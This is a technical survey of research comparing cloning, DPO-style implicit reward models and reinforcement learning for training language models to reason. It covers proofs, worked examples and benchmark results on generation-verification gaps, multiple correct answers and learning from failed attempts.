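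The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. This makes the implicit reward of every correct answer exactly δ higher than that of every wrong one. But it raises the chance of generating a correct answer by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), so if that chance was tiny before, it can still be tiny.

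Suppose the adding-up task has 40 numbers and one correct answer, and the reference model marks each number "in" or "out" with probability 1/2, so that all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible answers are equally likely. Setting δ/β = 5 makes the correct answer about 148 times as likely. The resulting model is a perfect verifier, but it writes the correct answer only about once in 7 billion attempts.

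The same example shows a limit of the argument about Q-functions. This policy is also soft-optimal for a simple reward, so its token scores form a soft Q-function. But the scores of the two choices for the first number differ by less than a billionth, because one correct answer hardly affects a sum over half a trillion completions. The scores differ much only near the end of the list. If the first 39 choices are right, the policy makes the last one correctly with probability 0.993, which requires only addition. For the policy to solve the problem half the time, δ/β would have to be about 28, and its early token scores would then have to reflect a plan. Token scores therefore have to contain the solution only when the policy is good at finding it, and an implicit reward model can be accurate long before then.

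Razin and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles. They trained explicit and implicit reward models, starting from a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. Each example contained a network of 10 points, one ordering of the points that formed a cycle, and one that did not. Both kinds of model ranked every training pair correctly, and on 200 new examples the implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%. The implicit models produced no correct cycles when they generated one answer for each training and test problem.

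### Reliance on particular words

If implicit reward models don't have to learn to generate, their lower accuracy on ordinary preference data must have another cause. Razin and colleagues attribute it to how training on one answer changes the scores of others. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector, its hidden representation, which tends to reflect the text's meaning. An explicit reward model computes its score from the vector for the whole answer. If the vectors stay fixed during training, raising the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar vectors, even if they use different words.

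The effect of training an implicit reward model also depends on the particular tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly", so training can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed vectors, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50%, no better than guessing, on pairs of tokens that never appeared as answers in training. The explicit model can still rank these pairs correctly if the vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

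The effect was even stronger in a small experiment where the vectors could change. The researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer answers expressing agreement with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over those expressing disagreement. Both learned the training answers perfectly. On rewordings such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

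The researchers then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same examples, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
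| Mathematics | New examples from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The mathematics results are the most relevant to reasoning. The two kinds of model did equally well on new solutions from the same source, though both were so accurate that a difference would be hard to see. On solutions from another source, the explicit models remained accurate while the implicit ones fell almost to chance. After training on chat, however, the implicit models were better at judging mathematics and code. That result is hard to explain if explicit models always learn a simpler rule that generalises more widely. Razin and colleagues do not fully explain it, and they expect other factors to also affect how well reward models generalise.

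The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap. It remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and it remained when they gave the explicit model the vectors for every token in the answer instead of only the last.

### Comparing the two explanations

Reliance on particular words would also explain the null result for ROUGE-L. That score depends on exact words in a particular order, so rewording a summary should change it. An explicit model's ability to recognise similar meanings would then be of little use, and we would expect no advantage from training against one. Both explanations predict this result, so it cannot help us choose between them.

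The two-word result is harder to explain by reliance on particular words. If that were the explanation, an explicit reward model should still have a clear advantage, because two-word summaries can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and the proof about unseen tokens concerns even shorter answers. But the training set contained tens of thousands of pairs, so it may have included most of the words that mattered. The result only slightly favours the hypothesis of a narrower search, given the possible problem with duplicate samples. Measuring the accuracy of both kinds of reward model on two-word summaries would be a more direct test.

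Razin and colleagues dispute only part of the hypothesis. They accept that generation-verification gaps may explain why policies trained with DPO are worse than policies trained against a reward model, but they object to using such gaps to explain why implicit reward models are less accurate judges. They add that reliance on particular words could itself make DPO policies worse. The ICLR submission by Swamy and colleagues does not discuss this objection.

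The proof by Razin and colleagues shows that a suitable implicit reward model exists, but it also does not show that training will find it or how many examples that would take. The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles gives a partial answer, since 1,000 examples were enough for both kinds of model. But because both scored close to 100% and the experiment used only one size of training set, it cannot show whether one kind needs fewer examples. Repeating it with 50, 100 or 200 examples would test the claim about data more directly.

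These experiments also don't test the narrower search on reasoning tasks. Swamy and colleagues worked only with summaries and cite other groups' results on reasoning, while Razin and colleagues measured how well reward models judge mathematical solutions, not how well policies trained with them solve problems. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment does show that a model can judge answers without being able to produce them. Their implicit reward model, which was also a DPO policy, fitted every recorded preference but could not write a correct answer. Using an explicit reward model would not easily have solved that problem either, because reinforcement learning needs the policy to produce some correct cycles to reward, however accurate the verifier is.

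## What copying costs when many solutions are correct

A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, which differ in method, order and wording, but cloning gives credit only for the one the demonstrator wrote. Suppose a teacher solves some quadratic equations by factoring and others with the formula, choosing arbitrarily. A model trained to copy her has to learn how often she uses each method, even though both give the right answer. A model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for correct answers can settle on one method.

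*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of feedback on problems with multiple correct answers: the full set of correct answers, one correct answer from a demonstrator, and whether the learner's own answer is correct. Cloning uses the second kind, and reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward uses the third. If a demonstrator always shows the same correct answer, the data don't show that others exist. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that the kind of feedback affects how fast regret grows when no function available to the learner fits the data perfectly.

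### Assumptions about the demonstrator and about the reward

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two assumptions that can make learning from demonstrations possible. It treats a complete answer as a single choice, so the number of tokens does not matter. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set Π. The alternative is that the reward function, which determines which answers are correct, belongs to a limited set R, and the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. For solutions written by students, the usual assumption requires a model of how particular students write, while the alternative requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

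If the demonstrator is always right, the guarantee for cloning is of order log|Π|/n, where Π is the policy class and n is the number of demonstrations, so it is useful only when Π is small. But a single reward function is compatible with a huge number of demonstrators. Suppose each question has five correct answers, and a demonstrator picks uniformly from some nonempty subset of them. Each question then has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible subsets. With 100 questions, there are 31¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁹, possible policies, all of which are always right under the same reward function.

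The logarithm of that number is about 343. Ignoring constants, the guarantee requires 34,300 demonstrations to reduce regret to 0.01 on a test with only 100 questions. If R contains only the true reward function, log|R| is zero and the learner needs no demonstrations. The figure of 34,300 overstates what a sensible clone would need, because a clone that has seen one answer to each question can repeat it. The bound is so large because it measures how well the clone matches the demonstrator's choices, and the task doesn't require matching them.

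When demonstrations are always optimal, assuming a small R is weaker than assuming a small Π. For each policy in Π, we can define an artificial reward function that accepts every answer the policy might give and rejects all others, so there are no more reward functions than policies. A learner that does well under the true demonstrator's artificial reward gives answers that the demonstrator might have given. Those answers are all correct because the demonstrator is always right; otherwise, the artificial reward would accept her mistakes too. Any guarantee for small sets of reward functions therefore also covers small sets of demonstrators. The example with 100 questions shows that the reverse is false.

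Joshi and colleagues give an extreme case in which a learner cannot copy the demonstrator accurately but still answers every question correctly. Suppose every question has two possible answers and both are correct. With 2n equally common questions and n demonstrations, at least half the questions never appear in the data, and the learner can only guess which answer the demonstrator would give to them. Its average total variation distance from the worst-case demonstrator is therefore at least 1/4.

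### Two cases in which maximum likelihood fails

Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can also give wrong answers by constructing a case with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate reward functions. The strict function, which is the true one, accepts only 0, so the demonstrator always answers 0. The lenient function accepts both answers. Maximum likelihood searches all the policies whose answers are always correct under at least one of the two functions.

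One such policy answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question. The lenient function accepts all of its answers, so the search includes this policy. The policy gives every demonstration a probability of 1, so no other policy has a higher likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally common questions, it answers at most 1% of the questions correctly.

The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network would probably learn it because it is much simpler. The theorem proves only that some maximum likelihood solution fails, and that better solutions do not have a higher likelihood.

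Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can still fail when each reward function is allowed only one policy, which chooses uniformly among the answers that the function accepts. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers. Function A accepts 100 of them, function B accepts 101, and the only answer they share is y. Function B is the true one, and the demonstrator always answers y. The policy for A gives y a probability of 1/100, and the policy for B gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the policy for A, which is right only 1% of the time. More data widens the gap, and after 1,000 demonstrations the likelihood of the policy for A is about 21,000 times that of the policy for B.

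A language model would have no trouble here, because it can learn to answer y every time, which neither uniform policy can do. Real models fall somewhere between the two cases. They are less restricted than the uniform policies and more biased toward simple functions than the unrestricted search. Joshi and colleagues showed that a small R does not by itself guarantee that maximum likelihood works, but they did not test whether fine-tuning a language model fails in either way.

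The cloned policy is still useful in the restricted version. Given about log|R|/ε demonstrations, it assigns a probability of at least 1/κ to some correct answer on all but a fraction ε of questions, where κ is the largest number of answers that any candidate function accepts for one question. If κ is 5, the model is right at least one time in five on those questions, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce. But when wording is free, κ can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, which makes the guaranteed probability too small to be useful.

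### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

Joshi and colleagues also describe a learner that succeeds whenever R is small. It gives every candidate reward function a weight of 1 at the start, then goes through the demonstrations one at a time. For each question, it chooses the answer whose supporters, the functions that accept it, have the largest total weight. It then sees the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights:

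- A function that rejects the demonstrated answer gets a weight of zero.
- A function that accepts both answers keeps its weight.
- A function that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's has its weight doubled.

Suppose there are ten functions, each with weight 1. Four accept only answer A, three accept only B, and three accept both. The learner chooses A, which has a total weight of 7 against 6 for B. If the demonstrator then answers B, the four functions that accept only A are removed, and the three that accept only B double in weight. The total falls from 10 to 9. The demonstration doesn't show whether A was also correct, but if A was wrong, the true function must be one of the three whose weight doubled.

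The total weight never rises, because the learner always chooses the answer with the most support. The weight of the true function doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidate functions. Without the doubling step, the learner could make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|, because each demonstration might eliminate only one function.

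To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner stores the version of itself from each round and answers each new question with a randomly chosen version. If every demonstration is correct, its regret is at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million functions and δ = 0.05, about 26,500 demonstrations bring this down to 0.01, however many correct answers each question has.

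Correct answers alone cannot identify the true reward function, so the learner chooses answers that many plausible reward functions accept. Searching for the best-supported answer is a form of planning, but the method differs from standard reinforcement learning because the learner never receives a score for its own answers. It also differs from cloning, because the learner does not try to predict what the demonstrator will write, and from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the true reward function. Joshi and colleagues point out that Syed and Schapire used a similar method in 2007.

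This result provides some support for Swamy and colleagues' idea that searching over reward functions can take less data than searching over policies. An important difference between the two methods is that theirs fits a single reward model, which is safer with preference data because the rejected answers can rule out a reward that is too lenient.

The learner needs less data but an enormous amount of computation, because it stores a weight for every function in R. A network with just ten 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, functions. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation could compete with cloning on language models.

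### Demonstrators who make mistakes, and learners that give several answers

If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the bound has an extra term of order √(Δ · log|R| / n), where Δ is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. With a million functions, 100,000 demonstrations and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this term is about 0.004, while the term that does not depend on mistakes is about 0.0001.

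Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner that gives one answer per question cannot avoid this slower rate, but one that gives two or more and is scored on the best can. The number of demonstrations needed to reach regret ε grows as 1/ε² in the worst case with a single answer, but only as 1/ε with two or more, even if the demonstrator is often wrong.

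In one example, a question has two possible answers, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right one with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% when ε is 0.01. A learner that gives one answer has to work out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. No demonstrations are needed if the learner gives two answers, because it can include both possibilities.

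More answers also reduce the dependence on the number of candidate functions from log|R| to log|R|/log k. With a million functions and 16 answers, it falls from 13.8 to 5. Joshi and colleagues had already proved a similar reduction for demonstrators who are always right. Chakraborty and Ma show that the reduction can vanish if a single policy must match the demonstrator under every function in R, although the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

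These guarantees count a question as solved if at least one of the k answers is right. A user who wants a single answer still needs a way to pick a correct one, so part of the work shifts from the generator to a verifier. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect verifier for future work.

### When some correct solutions are better than others

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) directly compares copying with learning from rewards. A verifier-free method receives n traces from an expert and no rewards. A verifier-based method samples n traces from the base model and receives a reward label for each, but has no access to the expert's traces. Verifier-based methods include reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling with a trained verifier.

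The reward in this theory depends on speed as well as correctness. Each token gets a reward of 0 until the trace reaches a correct solution, and 1 from then on, whatever the model writes next. Setlur and colleagues call this a bi-level reward. With a limit of H = 1,000 tokens, a trace that reaches a correct solution at token 301 receives a total reward of 700, one that reaches it at token 901 receives 100, and one that never does receives 0.

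Heterogeneity, written σ, measures how much the choice of each token changes the expected reward, added up over the trace. For a given policy, σ² is the variance of the total reward across traces for the same problem. If half the traces earn 700 and half earn 100, the mean is 400 and σ is 300. In their ICML summary, Setlur and colleagues say heterogeneity hurts cloning because cloned models try to mimic every style and length of expert reasoning, though differences in style alone do not add to σ. If every trace reached the solution at the same token, σ would be zero, however much the methods and wording differed.

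Anti-concentration is the condition that the base model produces better-than-average traces reasonably often. For a constant κ, which limits how far the expert may be from the base model, the condition requires that

P(reward ≥ mean + σ√κ) ≥ c

for every problem. In the example, with κ = 0.25, the threshold is 400 + 300 × 0.5 = 550. Half the traces exceed it, so c is 0.5. If only one trace in 1,000 succeeds and the rest earn nothing, c is 0.001.

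### A gap that grows with the square root of the length

Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any verifier-free method has regret of at least order σ/√n. If σ is proportional to H, the bound is of order H/√n.

Suppose H is 10,000 and half the expert's traces are fast and earn almost 10,000, while the other half are slow and earn almost nothing. With n = 10,000 traces, a learner can estimate the share of each type only to within about half a percentage point. If it writes slow traces half a percentage point too often, it loses about 50 in reward, which is of the same order as H/√n = 100. It could avoid the loss by writing only fast traces, but it can't identify them without reward data.

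The verifier-based method in the proof labels n traces from the base model and keeps every reward function that fits the labels closely enough. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these functions. Its regret is at most of order

(1/c) · H · log|R| / n

A reward function that was wrong on much more than a fraction log|R|/n of the base model's traces would probably have conflicted with the labels, and each error reduces the reward by at most H. The factor 1/c appears because the new policy concentrates on the best traces. If these make up a fraction c of the base model's output, all the errors could be among them, so the reward function's error rate could be up to 1/c times as high on the new policy's traces.

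Ignoring constants and logarithms, when H = n = 10,000, the regret is at least 100 for imitation and at most 1 with rewards. When n grows in proportion to H, the lower bound for imitation grows as √H, while the upper bound with rewards stays constant. This is the extra regret mentioned in the earlier discussion of horizon bounds for cloning.

These regrets are small as shares of the maximum reward of 10,000, at 1% for imitation and 0.01% with rewards. A gap of order √H becomes a smaller share of H as H grows, so the theorem alone does not predict that a gap in accuracy will widen as traces get longer. A regret of 100 could mean failing on 1% of problems or reaching every answer 100 tokens late. Setlur and colleagues argue that rewards must eventually help the model solve more problems, because the best permitted expert keeps improving as H grows.

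The lower bound is consistent with the result of Joshi and colleagues, whose learner gets a regret of order log|R|/n from demonstrations alone. That rate requires every demonstration to earn the highest possible reward, in which case σ is zero for the expert and the lower bound vanishes. Under a bi-level reward, a correct but slow trace is a suboptimal demonstration, and for those the regret bound of Joshi and colleagues also has a term that shrinks only as 1/√n. The √H gap therefore comes from differences in quality among solutions, and variety does not produce it when every demonstration is correct and the reward depends only on correctness.

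### Experiments with 3B, 8B and 32B models

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory with GPT2-xl, an older language model, on an artificial task. The model saw five numbers and had to write five others that were related to them by an unknown rule. These could appear anywhere in its output but had to be next to each other. The researchers trained one model by cloning the base model's own correct traces and another by reinforcement learning against a trained verifier. As they increased the token limit and the amount of data together, reinforcement learning's lead in reward, relative to the maximum, grew from 23% to 37% and then 42%. When they made the base model much less heterogeneous, cloning did better, mainly because the verifier was inaccurate on traces unlike those it had trained on.

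They then used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Full reinforcement learning required too much compute at long lengths, so they used best-of-N sampling to represent verifier-based methods. A verifier the same size as the generator chose among short solutions, and N increased with the token budget. The cloned models were trained on traces in which a random number of wrong attempts came before a correct one, and at test time they used majority voting over their successive attempts.

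With 16,384 training examples, best-of-N matched the cloned models with an eighth of the test-time tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it matched them with less than a sixth of the data. When the researchers increased the budget and data together for the 3-billion-parameter model, best-of-N's lead grew from 9% to 17% and then 20%. These leads must be relative differences, not percentage points, because all the accuracies were between roughly 28% and 40%.

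Setlur and colleagues also tested s1, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained by cloning traces from Google's Gemini. They used budget forcing to make s1 think for longer, then compared it with best-of-N at equal numbers of tokens. They sampled solutions of 512 tokens for MATH problems and 1,024 tokens for AIME problems. Best-of-N was more accurate on both, with total budgets of up to 4,096 tokens on MATH and 16,384 on AIME.

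The most direct test of heterogeneity used a budget of 1,024 tokens and divided the MATH problems into three groups by how heterogeneous they were. Compared with cloning, best-of-N was 2.1 points less accurate on the least heterogeneous problems, 2.6 points more accurate on the middle group, and 4.7 points more accurate on the most heterogeneous. This fits the theory, but there may be a simpler explanation. When the base model nearly always or nearly never solves a problem, the variance in reward is low and choosing among its samples can do little. The pattern might therefore appear even if heterogeneity did not make cloning harder.

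### How far the result reaches

The theorem compares n expert traces with n reward labels as if they took the same effort to produce. A person may need an hour to write an expert trace, whereas a program can label an attempt with very little computation if the answer is already known. Counting them equally therefore understates the practical advantage of rewards when a checker exists, and may overstate it when a stronger model can easily supply traces. A bi-level label also requires more than one correctness check, because it records where the solution first became correct. Binary search finds that point in a 10,000-token trace in about 14 checks.

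In the experiments, the verifier-free models also depended on a verifier, because the researchers built the expert traces by sampling from the base model and checking which attempts were correct. If the base model succeeds a quarter of the time, each correct solution takes four samples and four checks on average.

The expert in the theorem must also stay close to the base model. Setlur and colleagues measure the distance by the χ² divergence, which is the average over the base model's traces of

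(π_expert(y | x) / π_base(y | x) − 1)²

and must not exceed κ. Consider an expert that simply keeps the base model's correct traces and discards the rest. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the divergence is 1/p − 1. For the value of κ that the researchers used when checking their assumptions on MATH, 0.5, such an expert is close enough only if the base model already succeeds two times in three. At a success rate of 1%, the divergence is 99. A much stronger teacher, whose traces the base model would almost never write, falls outside the theorem, although developers often clone such teachers. The comparison with s1 is therefore an experiment on a case that the theory does not cover.

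Setlur and colleagues found that about a quarter of the correct traces on MATH exceeded the anti-concentration threshold. They multiply this fraction by the base model's accuracy to get c for all traces. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, c is about 0.0025, so the upper bound on regret is 400 times larger than with c = 1. Since the theorem uses the lowest c of any problem, a few very hard problems can make its guarantee useless.

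The main theorem also shows only that the separation occurs for some base models. One example in the proof uses a single problem. The base model solves it more than 60% of the time, and its failed traces stay wrong however long they run. The lower bound applies to the worst case among several possible experts and reward functions, so a clone of any particular expert may do much better. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that cloned students could match an expert trained with reinforcement learning.

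The MATH experiments are weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and uses a verifier on every test problem, while a model trained with reinforcement learning normally answers without one. Giving the cloned model a verifier at test time too would separate the benefit of checking from the disadvantage of copying. The expert traces may also have handicapped cloning. The researchers joined wrong attempts to a correct one at random, and the cloning loss weights tokens in wrong attempts and correct solutions equally, so the model learned to write both.

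## What a model learns from its failed attempts

A model can learn from its own failed attempts which plausible steps don't work and how to recover after taking one. Polished solutions don't show either because they leave out the mistakes.

### A graph with dead ends

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, work out the consequences for a model that must find a path through a graph. A single edge leads from the source to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K stages that ends in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. Each stage has a left node and a right node joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge links each stage to the next. A wrong branch is like an approach to a problem that fails only at the end.

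The model chooses each move using only the last edge it took and its direction along that edge. After pretraining, it picks at random among all the edges at a node, including the one it just used. Suppose L is 5 and the model is walking back towards the fork. At the right node of a stage, five edges lead back and one leads forward, so it keeps walking back with probability 5/6. At the left node, one edge leads back and five lead forward, so the probability is 1/6.

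Behavioural cloning trains this model on shortest paths from the source to a leaf. Every move on these paths goes forward, so training pushes the probability of continuing forward towards 1. The demonstrations contain no backward moves, so the probabilities for when the model is heading back stay at 5/6 and 1/6. When the cloned model reaches a wrong leaf, its chance of retreating through a stage without turning round is 5/6 × 1/6 = 5/36. Each time it turns round, it walks all the way to the same leaf again. Every extra stage therefore multiplies its escape time by about 36/5, or 7.2.

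In the reinforcement learning version, the model samples its own walks. Its reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty proportional to the length of the walk. In the analysis, each walk continues until it reaches the target, so rewards differ only by the length penalty. The update at each state compares the possible moves by the average number of steps remaining after each. When the model is backing out of a wrong branch, turning round would add another trip to the leaf, so training favours continuing to back out.

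This signal can be misleading early in training. A model heading back in the middle of a branch may have come from a wrong leaf, or it may have turned round by accident on the way to the right one. The update can therefore make the model more likely to go forward again. As forward moves become reliable, accidental turns disappear, and the model heads back only after reaching a wrong leaf. Wei and Kim prove that the probabilities of continuing forward and of continuing to retreat then both approach 1.

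The trained model takes on the order of W·K steps to find a target, while the clone takes at least on the order of W·L^K. With W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, these come to 9 and 375. With K = 10, they are 30 and about 29 million. These figures leave out constant factors. The recurrence in the proof also gives average step counts, and a standard formula for random walks gives them for the model before either kind of training.

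| Stages (K), with W = 3 and L = 5 | Reinforcement learning | Cloning | Pretrained only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | about 3,200 | about 440 |
| 10 | 106 | about 3.2 billion | about 4,000 |

Cloning perfect solutions makes this model much slower than it was after pretraining, because it now returns to the wrong leaf after every mistake instead of wandering as the pretrained model does.

The size of the gap depends on the model having no memory of where it has been. Wei and Kim also consider a helper program that stops the model from taking the same edge twice in the same direction. With this helper, the clone needs on the order of W·K·L steps, which is 45 in the small example and 150 in the large one. A language model can read its earlier attempts in its context, which gives it some of the memory the helper provides, so an exponential gap is less likely.

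Their last theorem shows that if the pretrained model clones walks written by the reinforcement-trained model, it also finds the target in a number of steps of order W·K. The loss is the same as for the first clone, so the improvement comes from the data, which now include retreats from wrong leaves. In a further experiment, the researchers supplied the correct move for a random share of the backward states, and the clone got faster as that share grew. In this setting, reinforcement learning is valuable because it produces examples of retreat without anyone having to write them.

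### Cloning traces that contain mistakes

Experiments with language models partly support this. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used behavioural cloning to train two models on 30,000 computer-generated maze solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes. The second stage improved the models' backtracking, as Wei and Kim's result would predict, and made them better at following the maze's rules.

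In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, cloning lowered the frequency of backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4, although the cloned model's traces were longer than the base model's. Reinforcement learning barely changed the total but shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve.

If the data are what matters, adding failed attempts to a cloning dataset should help. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) added traces that ended in wrong answers. Their method improved results outside the training domain by 5.51% compared with cloning only correct traces. Cloning makes the failed traces more likely, so the gain cannot have come from penalising mistakes. Tian and colleagues point out that many failed traces contain valid steps, and that including these traces reduces overfitting.

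Backtracking is harder to copy. *Project Aletheia* (2026) trained a small model on 496 traces in which an error leads to a contradiction and then a repair. Only the model trained on these traces made such repairs, and it did so just 5% of the time. Training on traces that branch too often can also hurt. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1-0528's traces improved by up to 5.1% on AIME 2025 when the traces that branched most often were left out.

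Models do not always learn to backtrack through reinforcement learning alone. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), reinforcement learning made no progress on sudoku when it started from the base model. A 3-billion-parameter model that first cloned solutions with five backtracks each solved 28.9% of puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 14.4% when the cloned solutions had none. On Countdown, one backtrack per solution worked best. Reinforcement learning can also change search behaviour that a model has already learned. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that a model trained to imitate a fixed search procedure developed some new search strategies after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

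### How a penalty moves probability

Reinforcement learning also penalises failed attempts directly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives how this penalty affects a single token choice. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model chose a token with probability p and the attempt failed, the update lowers that token's logit in proportion to p(1 − p). It raises every other token's logit in proportion to p times that token's probability.

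Suppose a model is solving x² = 3x. It has a 0.5 probability of dividing both sides by x, which loses the solution x = 0. It factors with probability 0.3, uses the quadratic formula with probability 0.15 and does something useless with probability 0.05. If we treat each option as one token and take a step of size 1, the two possible updates are as follows.

| Next step | Before | After penalising division | After rewarding factoring |
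|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by x | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.433 |
| Factor | 0.30 | 0.367 | 0.373 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.15 | 0.170 | 0.144 |
| Something useless | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The penalty makes both correct methods more likely, whereas the reward for factoring makes the formula less likely. But the penalty contains no information about which alternatives are right, so it also makes the useless option slightly more likely. It therefore relies on the model already giving sensible steps a higher probability than useless ones. The factor 1 − p is close to zero when the model is nearly sure of a token, so penalising a failed answer barely changes habits such as ordinary grammar.

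Penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones have exactly the same effect when averaged over everything the model might write. The probabilities of being right and being wrong add up to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Any difference in practice must come from how training departs from this average. With eight attempts at the equation, for example, there is a 27% chance that none uses the formula. If none does, rewarding the correct attempts lowers the formula's probability even though it works. Algorithms also typically reuse each batch for several updates, so the later updates use attempts sampled from an earlier version of the policy.

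### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 competition problems with eight attempts at each, using only the correct attempts in one run and only the wrong ones in another. The table gives pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
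|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that never received a reward for a correct answer was almost as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. It also kept the variety of the base model's outputs, while the model trained only on correct attempts lost 5.7 points at pass@256 on MATH. The AIME differences are less reliable because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

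This success depended on what the model already knew. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. One of them, a 4-billion-parameter model, can answer with thinking turned on or off. Penalising only its incorrect attempts raised its MATH score with thinking off to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with thinking on before training. Rewarding only its correct attempts brought no improvement. Accuracy declined when the negative-only training continued for hundreds of steps, but giving correct attempts a small weight prevented this.

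A follow-up paper, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to tasks where a checker can be trusted only when it rejects an answer. A program that fails a published test is wrong, but one that passes may still have a bug. Of the programs by a 4-billion-parameter model that passed the published tests, 21% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65% on the TACO benchmark. The method therefore penalises failures and never rewards passes. It scales each penalty by the share of attempts at the problem that passed, and it ignores problems on which every attempt failed, because nothing then indicates where the probability taken from the failures should go.

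On CodeContests, this raised pass@512 from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. GRPO did best at pass@1, with 37.2%, compared with 26.9% for the new method and 25.0% for the base model. Training on failures alone therefore let the model solve more problems within 512 attempts but barely improved its first answer, unlike in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Someone who wants a single answer would do better with GRPO here, even though it rewarded some faulty programs.

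Penalties may also not be enough where answers are open-ended. *EAPO* (2026) found that training on only good or only bad answers made a question-answering model worse. Heavier penalties made its answers longer and more varied, but also made training less stable.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Penalising a whole trace also makes its correct steps less likely. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new mathematics problems with solutions, then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them.

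Training on the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions to the same problems helped as much as doubling the number of problems. Adding many more eventually stopped helping, and on grade-school problems it made the model worse. The checker tested only final answers, so solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps passed. Deliberately adding more such steps to the training solutions produced a model that did worse than the one that had written the solutions.

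The researchers then used failed solutions. Running DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong answers did no better than cloning, but they got better results by finding the step that ruined each failed solution. To find it, they sampled several continuations from the end of each step and estimated the chance of still reaching the right answer. If the chance is 60% after the second step, 55% after the third and 5% after the fourth, the fourth step is the "first pit". They cut the failed solution off there and used the shortened version as the rejected answer in DPO.

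This matched the accuracy that cloning would reach with eight times as many synthetic problems, though that figure excludes the compute spent on sampling continuations. Setlur, Garg and colleagues also prove that an idealised version, in which the two answers share every step before the critical one, is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by how much it changes the chance of success. The shared steps cancel in the DPO formula, so training does not penalise them.

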